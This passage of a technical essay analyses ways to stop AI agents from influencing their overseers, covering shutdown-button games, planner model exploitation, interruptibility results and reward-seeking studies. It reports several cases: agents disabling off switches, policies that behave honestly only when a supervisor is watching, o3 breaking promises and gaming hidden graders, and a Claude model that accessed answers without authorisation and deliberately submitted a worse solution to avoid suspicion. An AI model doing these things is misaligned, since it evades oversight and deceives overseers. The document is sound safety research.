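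v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, Z ~ P(Z | do(A)), A′ ~ d′, C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(Z)).

A distribution d is optimal if no d′ achieves a higher v_d(d′) than d does. The agent must do as well as possible given the Z that its behaviour produces, while getting no credit for its effect on Z. The definition is circular, but Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such distribution exists.

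The circle does no harm in the report example, because care is the best response to every d and therefore the only fixed point. As under decoupled approval, this is because one action influences the overseer and a different one receives the credit.

Problems arise when the best action both depends on Z and changes Z. The scores in Taylor's game with paperclips and a shutdown button are as follows.

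| Action | Score if the button is unpressed | Score if the button is pressed | What really happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 10 | Unpressed |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Pressed |
| Make ten paperclips | 10 | 0 | Pressed |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | 9 | 0 | Unpressed |

Each action leads to a column in which another action scores higher. If p is the probability of a press, shutting down is worth 10p and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − p), which gives the half-and-half mixture described earlier and a v of 5. But the actual score is always 0. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button and there are no paperclips. If it makes ten, the human presses the button and the paperclips score nothing. The formula treats the agent's action and the button as separate draws, so it includes the value of making ten paperclips with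 the button unpressed, which never happens.

Taylor also tried a game with ten steps. The agent can make one paperclip per step, and the human presses the button once there are eight. The score is the number of paperclips if the button stays unpressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if it is pressed. Taylor proposed an agent that stops after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half, for an expected score of 5. The agent can do better by making eight, looking at the button, then shutting down if the human has pressed it and making two more if not. Taking the chance of a press as 50%, this is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so Taylor's mixture isn't a fixed point.

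To find one, compare this "make and look" policy, worth 2p + 10(1 − p), with shutting down at once, worth 10p. The two are equal when p = 5/9. The agent then makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately otherwise, and v is 50/9, or about 5.6. In reality, the first policy always leads to a press and scores 2, while shutting down immediately scores 0, so the average score is 10/9. An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and make nine paperclips. The formula removes the motive to destroy the button, but the agent does very little useful work.

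### A fixed distribution for the cut variable

Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler version in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. It also uses two distributions over actions, but the agent optimises only one. The designers choose the other in advance, and it alone determines how likely each value of Z is. This is the severed objective with a default action drawn at random. It removes the circularity, and there is always a single best action. In the table above, the agent makes ten paperclips if the chance of a press under the designers' distribution is below one half, and shuts down if the chance is higher.

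Taylor objected that the fixed distribution may bear little relation to what the agent actually does. If the default behaviour never provokes a press, the agent is certain that nobody will press the button, so it makes no effort to check. One suggested repair is to update the probability of a press after every real action, ignoring only the effect of the action being considered. The agent would then start to watch the button as soon as it had done something that might provoke a press.

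Taylor's remaining worry was that an agent of this kind might rewrite itself. Suppose it now puts the chance of a press at 10% and knows that its estimate will rise to 90% after eight paperclips. Its current calculation assumes a 10% chance whatever it does, so its later caution looks like a mistake. It would therefore expect to gain from fixing its estimate at 10% permanently. The rock-gathering agent that avoids the user has a similar motive.

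### The lottery

Three years later, a comment on Armstrong's post described a way for the agent to cheat. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the button unless the ticket wins, so if the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won.

Suppose the designers' distribution puts the chance of an unpressed button at 0.9. Ordinary work earns 10 points if the button is unpressed and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 9. The ticket wins 1,000 points with a probability of one in a million. A planner that conditions on the button computes

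P(win | unpressed, plan) = P(win and unpressed | plan) / P(unpressed | plan) = 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁶ = 1.

It values the plan at 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 points, a hundred times the value of honest work, when the plan really earns about a thousandth of a point. The probability of an unpressed button stays at 0.9 in the calculation because the designers fixed it, even though the plan makes a press almost certain. (The comment claims that the pressed case looks just as good, but in this set-up a press means the ticket lost.)

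The trick fails if the planner sets the button by intervention. Under do(unpressed), the button stays unpressed whether or not the ticket wins, so the button carries no news about the ticket:

P(win | do(unpressed), plan) = 10⁻⁶.

The plan is then worth 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 0.0009 points, so the agent goes to work. Taylor and Olah's formula already draws the outcome under do(Z), so the lottery doesn't affect it.

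Designers could still condition by accident, because a model trained to continue recorded histories does so by default. If they give it "the overseer remained strict" and ask what score the report got, it predicts the score from cases where the overseer remained strict. An agent could exploit this by flattering the overseer unless an important client loved the report. The overseer would then remain strict only when the client loved the report, so the model would predict a high score.

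### The coin

Intervention also has a downside. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and everything else is worth nothing. The agent can't influence the button, so there is no path to cut. It should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5 points.

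Under Taylor and Olah's formula, the agent makes paperclips every time. The formula draws the state of the button separately from the outcome, so the coin the agent sees has no bearing on the button state that determines its score. A paperclip is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 after either result, and a staple is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1. The agent ignores a sure sign that the button will be pressed, and loses a point on average. In a more realistic case, the agent would see its operators walking towards the button and keep working when it should be leaving its work in a safe state.

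A planner can avoid this by drawing Z from its distribution given what the agent has already observed. The planner then assumes a press after heads and no press after tails, and the agent earns 2.5. The agent still has no incentive to control the button, because the coin landed before the agent chose. But if the agent instead observes an overseer's smile that its own last report caused, the same procedure carries the agent's past influence forward, just as resetting the baseline at every decision does.

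### When observations contradict the edited model

A planner with the path cut regularly observes events that its planning model rules out. Its response depends on whether the designers cut the path before or after fitting the model.

Suppose the agent sends a flattering report by chance, and it scores 2. The planning world, with leniency held at 0, predicted a score of 0. If the designers fit their model with leniency already held at 0, the model can only attribute the 2 points to quality. Its estimate of the flattering report's quality rises from 0 to 2, so the planner prefers that report to the careful one, which scores 1. Holtman's separation prevents this as long as the record includes leniency, because L learns from what really happened and the path is cut only afterwards. In a system where a single network both learns and plans, every prediction error could lead the network to relearn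 the influence the designers removed.

Contradictions can also arise inside the planning world, because the people in it react to the edit. Holtman describes simulations in which the modelled people physically attack the agent because their input terminal doesn't work. Real people have a working terminal and no such reason to attack, but the agent still chooses its real actions to do well in the planning world, where the attack is coming. He warns that giving the modelled people better weapons to deter the agent from fighting could make the real agent more dangerous in this design.

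His version of the question-answering counterfactual oracle has a milder form of the problem. To avoid self-fulfilling prophecies, it predicts what would happen if everyone who consulted it saw a blank screen. But people who see a blank screen may ask a second oracle, whose answers would then influence what the first one predicts. L also has no direct evidence of what people would do after seeing a blank screen, because real users never see one. Designers can provide some evidence by withholding answers at random.

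### What a strong search finds

An edited planning world tends to be further from the data than an unedited one, and the agent searches it for the highest score. *RENEW* (2026) gives the usual definition of *model exploitation*: a policy finds transitions that the learned model misestimates and uses them to earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. The more options the agent searches, the more it overestimates the score of the one it picks, as the earlier calculation showed. Recent work on planners also examines how far ahead they can safely look.

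*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that practically any two models that don't rank all policies identically are exploitable if the agent can vary its policy continuously. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. A severed planner's planning world is supposed to differ from reality about flattery, so the relevant comparison is with the planning world it would have if L were exact. The theorem applies to that pair too.

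The reversals may be tiny, so the paper also asks when both models can disagree by more than some tolerance ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any next event, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

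With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends H only to 101 steps. Because δ is the worst-case error, a model that is excellent on ordinary reports but completely wrong about flattering ones has δ = 1, which reduces H to 2 steps. This supports planning over short horizons, which Holtman proposes for other reasons.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what search does to learned models. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model rated best, sampled again around those, and repeated this 30 times. On each of 148 problems, the researchers carried out the current plan after every round.

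| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The model's predicted cost fell throughout, but the plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that at least one round had solved. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Exploitation is thus common with current models but far from universal.

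Tian and colleagues traced the worst case to an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model therefore underestimated by half how far an action changed the position, though its error on held-out data looked normal. The search found plans that relied on this underestimate. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, success rose to 82%. An overseer's recorded marks could easily contain a similar error, for instance if half of them date from before a change in the marking scheme.

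A good fit to the record can mean very little. In Holtman's extreme example, a lookup table stores the next state for every recorded state, so it predicts the record perfectly while ignoring the action. Holtman relies on random exploration and a preference for simple models to rule out such tables.

The failing plans were also hard to recognise. Predicted cost distinguished them from successful plans barely better than chance, and measures of how unusual the predicted states were did little better. This limits two safeguards that Holtman proposes: stopping the agent if its best plan has too high an expected reward, and capping the reward it can expect. These safeguards work against an expected reward of 10^10000 points, but they wouldn't catch an error that scores flattery at 1.5 when care is worth 1, because 1.5 is an ordinary score.

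Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. A small network infers the agent's action from two successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, while a penalty on disagreement among five models reached 61%. Designers couldn't apply the check to the cut variable, because the planning world is deliberately inconsistent there, with flattery having no effect on the overseer, but they could apply it to everything else.

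A better model is not always enough. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simply adding search to a strong agent made it perform worse. The paper attributes the drop to how search interacts with the learned estimates of long-run value, which tend to be too high, and reports that addressing the overestimates consistently improved performance.

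Replanning helped a great deal in the wall task. When the agent could see where it had ended up and plan again, with ten rounds of search per plan, it solved 88% of the problems by the second plan. Replanning helps a severed planner less. A robot on the wrong side of a wall can see that its plan has failed, but an agent that flatters because of an error in its severed score sees a pleased overseer and a high mark. Nothing it observes shows what mark a strict overseer would have given, so its next plan can repeat the error.

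## How the same leak differs between modified rewards and modified planners

An error in the severed score can lead both a reward-trained agent and a severed planner to send the same flattering report. The error affects them through different mechanisms, so a fix that immediately stops one from sending the report may not change what the other does.

### Three leaks in two agents

Three versions of the report example each have one leak, with numbers chosen so that flattery can get a severed score of 1.5 while care gets 1. In the first, the simulator uses the wrong formula (c = 1.5). In the second, it holds leniency at 0 but attributes three quarters of leniency's effect to a proxy, the friendliness of the overseer's messages (w = 0.75). In the third, a reviewer the designers don't know about gives flattery an extra 1.5 points.

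An agent with modified rewards learns from the severed scores of the reports it sends in training, while an agent with a modified planner computes the severed score of every report it could send and picks the highest.

| Leak | Agent trained on severed scores | Severed planner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | Receives 1.5 whenever it tries flattery in training | Computes 1.5 for flattery at every decision |
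| Proxy | Receives 1.5, because the designers insert the friendliness they recorded | Computes 1.5 if it predicts friendliness from the report, 0 if it predicts friendliness from the assumed leniency |
| Unknown reviewer | Receives 1.5 if its scores come from real reviews | Computes 1.5 only if its model has learned from scores that include the reviewer |

The proxy behaves differently in the two designs because their calculations happen at different times. The trained agent gets its score after the overseer has replied, so the designers already have a friendly message to copy into the simulator. The planner has to forecast the message before it sends anything. If friendliness has always matched leniency, a forecast based on the report fits the data just as well as one based on leniency, but only the forecast based on leniency closes the leak.

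Timing matters for the other leaks too. If the designers deleted the faulty simulator after training, the trained agent would go on flattering, whereas the planner consults its simulator every time it plans. A reviewer who joins after training has no effect on a policy that has stopped learning, but a planner that keeps updating its model may start to flatter months after release, once its record includes a few flattering reports that this reviewer has scored.

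### Whether the agent has to try flattery first

A policy-gradient learner can only reinforce flattery that it has tried. Let p be the probability that it flatters, and let its one parameter be x = ln(p/(1 − p)). A flattering report moves x up by 1.5α(1 − p), and a careful one moves it down by αp, where α is the step size. The average change per report is therefore

1.5αp(1 − p) − αp(1 − p) = αgp(1 − p),

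where g = 0.5 is flattery's lead. The change is zero when p is zero. If we add up these average steps, the number of reports the agent needs before it flatters half the time is about

(k + 2 ln k − 1/k)/(αg),

where k = (1 − p)/p is the initial odds against flattery. With α = 0.1, an agent that starts at 10% flattery needs about 270 reports. One that starts at 0.1% needs about 20,000, and one that starts at one in a million needs 20 million.

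The product p(1 − p)g is also the covariance between flattery and the score. Biologists use the Price equation to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track how traits change in reinforcement learning. In one set of training runs, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait's level followed the equation closely, and a trait that no action displayed could not change.

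In a real run, flattery can become rarer than the average suggests. Flattering reports are rare to begin with, and each rewarded careful report between them makes flattery slightly rarer, so a short run may end before the agent has tried flattery at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports something similar in models that had to decide whether to abandon a familiar action after it failed. Reinforcement learning made them switch more where switching was rewarded, but if switching was rare in the text they had first learned from, they didn't discover it during reinforcement learning and switched even less.

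The planner needs no such experience. It will choose flattery at its first decision if its search includes a flattering report, even if no agent has ever sent one. The simulator's error may have gone uncorrected only because nobody had tried flattery and recorded the result. The unknown reviewer is different, because that reviewer really does give points for flattery. A planner that learns only from its record can't count those points until somebody's flattery has earned them.

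This advantage of reward-based severance is smaller for language models than the formula may suggest. They learn from human writing, which contains a lot of flattery, so p is unlikely to start near one in a million.

### What a corrected simulator changes

Suppose the designers discover the error and set c to 0, so that careful reports now score a full point higher than flattering ones. The planner sends a careful report at its next decision. The trained agent doesn't change until the designers train it again, and the same formula gives the number of reports this takes. If it flatters 99% of the time, it needs about 1,100 more reports before it is careful half the time. If it had trained on the faulty score for longer and reached 99.9%, it would need about 10,000. The designers can shorten the retraining by giving the agent careful reports to imitate, since it can learn from these without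 first trying one itself.

The drawback of the planner's quick recovery is that its search will find the next largest error just as quickly. If the simulator also overrates some other trick, the planner may switch straight from flattery to that trick, whereas a trained agent would first have to come across it.

### Algorithms that ignore the overseer's interventions

Both agents are meant to ignore influence on the overseer, but they can do so for different reasons. Studies of interruption show that much depends on the learning algorithm.

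In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that may learn to disable the button their operator uses to interrupt them. They proved that Q-learning already avoids this problem and that a small change lets Sarsa avoid it too.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. They traced the difference to one term. Each algorithm estimates an action's value as the immediate reward r plus a discounted estimate of what follows:

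- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best available next action
- virtual Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy
- empirical Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), with a′ the action actually executed.

Only empirical Sarsa's estimate includes the overseer's intervention. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, even though the overseer intervenes during training. Virtual Sarsa ignores interventions despite learning about the policy it is following, which contradicts an earlier explanation that algorithms that learn this way adapt to interventions.

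To test this, Langlois and Everitt built a small world in which an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Langlois and Everitt also tested evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, much like the outer loops that revealed long-run influence to myopic learners.

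| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs produced these policies. The averages follow from the rewards because the world swaps the agent's choice of setting in 10% of episodes. An honest agent would average 1.8. The evolved policy scores higher by behaving well whenever the supervisor is simulating it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their very low rewards, because these algorithms cheat openly, which shows the overseer that the reward has a flaw.

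Ignoring interventions has a drawback, which appeared in two further worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolved policies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An agent that assumes its chosen actions will always be carried out can't foresee damage to its ability to act.

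Designers can sometimes get both results right by changing which action they record. If they log the action the drunken agent chose instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and should learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current situation. It doesn't work for the supervisor's simulation, which depends on what the policy would do in other situations.

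These experiments compared learning algorithms without severing rewards or editing planners. They still show that an agent trained on real rewards can learn to act as if an overseer had no effect. In Q-learning, this happens because the update makes a false assumption, so the result is more like planner-based severance than the usual contrast between training and planning would suggest.

### Accurate knowledge and costly blunders

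Even if a severed planner has learned that flattery makes the overseer more lenient, it doesn't use this fact when choosing actions. This protects the overseer from manipulation but can lead the planner to blunder.

Suppose 30% of reports contain a serious mistake, which a strict overseer always catches and a lenient one never does. The agent loses 2 points if a mistake gets through, and checking the report first lowers its score by 0.2. A severed planner plans as if the overseer were strict, so it skips the check. If its flattery, or just its good service, has made the overseer lenient, skipping the check loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points on average and saves 0.2.

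An agent trained to optimise the same severed score would also learn to skip the check, because the score counts every mistake as caught. The two agents may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. The trained agent may know from other experience that this overseer no longer catches mistakes. Depending on what it has learned to aim for, it could warn the overseer or hide a mistake on purpose. The planner would do neither, and would make the same error wherever its planning world had the same fault.

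An agent trained on a perfect severed score could learn either "write the best report" or "get the best mark from whoever is grading", because both goals earn the same reward as long as the training scores ignore flattery. Redwood Research describes a general model in which training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes it to be selected, and prior tendencies also influence the result. If two goals cause the same behaviour in training, prior tendencies must determine which one the agent learns.

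Suppose the agent has learned to seek marks, and in use it assigns probability m to the real overseer's mark being the one that counts. Flattery is worth 2m and care is worth 1, so the agent flatters once m exceeds one half. Influence leaks back here even if the severed score contains no error. The incentive theorem doesn't rule this out, because Farquhar and colleagues state it for agents that are optimal for the severed objective. A severed planner avoids the problem if its designers wrote the objective into the program.

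### Reward-seeking over a training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether trained models aim at the grader's approval. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents state that the grader prefers double quotes in code and users prefer single quotes, while the other copy's state the reverse. If the first copy then uses more double quotes than the second, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the users'.

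Stating both preferences is essential because when the researchers described only one authority's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so the test couldn't distinguish between the authorities. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

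They then examined four stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law rose from early to late training. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then faced a task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

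| Stage of training | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. Compared with believing that the grader rewards honesty, believing that it rewards completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. Late in training, the model that believed the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before reading any documents, so most of the late difference came from the model breaking fewer promises after learning that the grader wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify records.

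In a related effect, training that rewarded cheating made models shift further towards the grader's preference. For one coding habit, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The increase was smaller in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

The study covers a single production run and mostly short coding tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't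 work well. It is therefore unclear how common reward-seeking is, but the o3 result is still good evidence that it can grow.

Reward-seeking may also appear only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. This version cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary one on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its surroundings, it misbehaved on those requests too. An agent whose overseer grades its reports is always in such a setting.

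### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit of flattering one client earns reward only on that client's reports, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, can earn reward on any task. *Physics of RL* examines this difference in a toy model. Reward-seeking could still dominate when it started out rarer if the training was more diverse. The boundary of the region where it dominated was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each halving of its initial frequency took about the same proportional increase in diversity to offset.

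Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, restates such arguments in terms of measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it across several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the amount of compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

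Designers using path severance might train an agent on many overseers and many kinds of report so that it can't learn one overseer's weaknesses. If the prediction holds, this training would discourage narrow tricks but encourage the agent to identify its grader and satisfy it. None of these studies used severed scores, so whether severance weakens that tendency is unknown.

### Agents that combine training and planning

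Some agents learn a policy by practising inside a learned model of the world. Designers can edit that model to hold the overseer's leniency fixed, as they would with a planner's model, and then train the policy on simulated reports. Carroll and colleagues used a similar but simpler setup when they trained a recommender inside a learned simulator of its users.

Such a policy has to try flattery before it can learn it, but only in simulation, where 20,000 attempts that would take years with real overseers might take minutes. Correcting the model doesn't change the policy's behaviour until the policy has practised again, though this requires no new overseers. If the policy has only encountered the edited world, it may also have no accurate picture of how people respond to flattery.

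A language model that reasons in text before it acts combines the two differently. Training determines its general tendencies, and the model can then find by reasoning particular actions that training never reinforced. Højmark and colleagues show a version of o3 that added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the same way, a model that had learned to seek high marks could work out that flattery would please a particular overseer, even if it had never flattered anyone in training.

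Designers can't easily make the planner's cut in such a model because it has no separate planning world to edit. They could tell it in its instructions that the overseer's opinions will never change, but it may not believe this. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned on documents partly for this reason. They expected a model to doubt false statements in its prompt, or to recognise them as a test and respond accordingly.

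Fine-tuning might therefore roughly edit the model's beliefs about its overseer, but the new belief could still fail to affect its plans. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the instilled facts in some environments, even when they could state them if asked directly. A model that infers one authority's wishes from another's might likewise learn that the overseer can't be swayed but still expect friendlier messages after flattery, which would leave the proxy open to influence.

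| Question | Trained on severed scores | Severed planner | Trained inside an edited world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does an error act? | During training | At every decision | During simulated practice |
| Must the agent try flattery first? | Yes | No, if its search includes flattery | Yes, but only in simulation |
| When does a corrected simulator help? | After retraining | At the next decision | After more simulated practice |
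| Can accurate knowledge of the overseer affect its choices? | Yes | Not through the cut path | Only if it learned about people elsewhere |
| What is the most direct sign of a leak? | Flattery spreads during training | Flattery outscores care in the planning world | Either of these |

### Observations that would reveal a leak

With a planner, the designers can inspect the severed scores of a careful report and a flattering one, which are 1 and 1.5. They can then change one part of the model, rerun the decision and check whether the choice changes. The designers intentionally made the planned overseer differ from the real one, so a mismatch between the two is not a sign of a leak.

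A trained policy may have no such scores to inspect, so its designers have to watch its behaviour, and they can easily look too early. In the example that starts at 0.1% flattery and takes about 20,000 reports to reach 50%, the rate stays below 1% for the first 18,000. An auditor who reads 100 reports during that period will probably see no flattery. The rate then climbs from 1% to 50% over only about 2,200 more reports.

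This favours continuous checks over occasional ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across the steps of reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. It also reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. Test results can therefore mislead in either direction.

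A language model's written reasoning helps show whether it is considering the grader, but it is an incomplete record. In tests designed to elicit such reasoning, the two o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned a grader and the prompt didn't mention grading.

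Experiments support the claims that reinforcement can spread a behaviour only after a trained model has tried it, that the choice of algorithm can determine whether an agent adapts to its overseer, and that search exploits errors in a planner's model. The differences in how the proxy returns, how fast a repair works and what an auditor would see are reasoned from the structure of the agents and the numbers in the report example.

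None of these experiments gave the same faulty severed score to a reward-trained agent and to a planner. A simple experiment could compare the two directly. Researchers could plant one known error in a simulator, use the simulator to train one agent and to guide another, and count how many reports each sends before it starts to flatter. They could then correct the error and count how many more reports each sends before it stops flattering.
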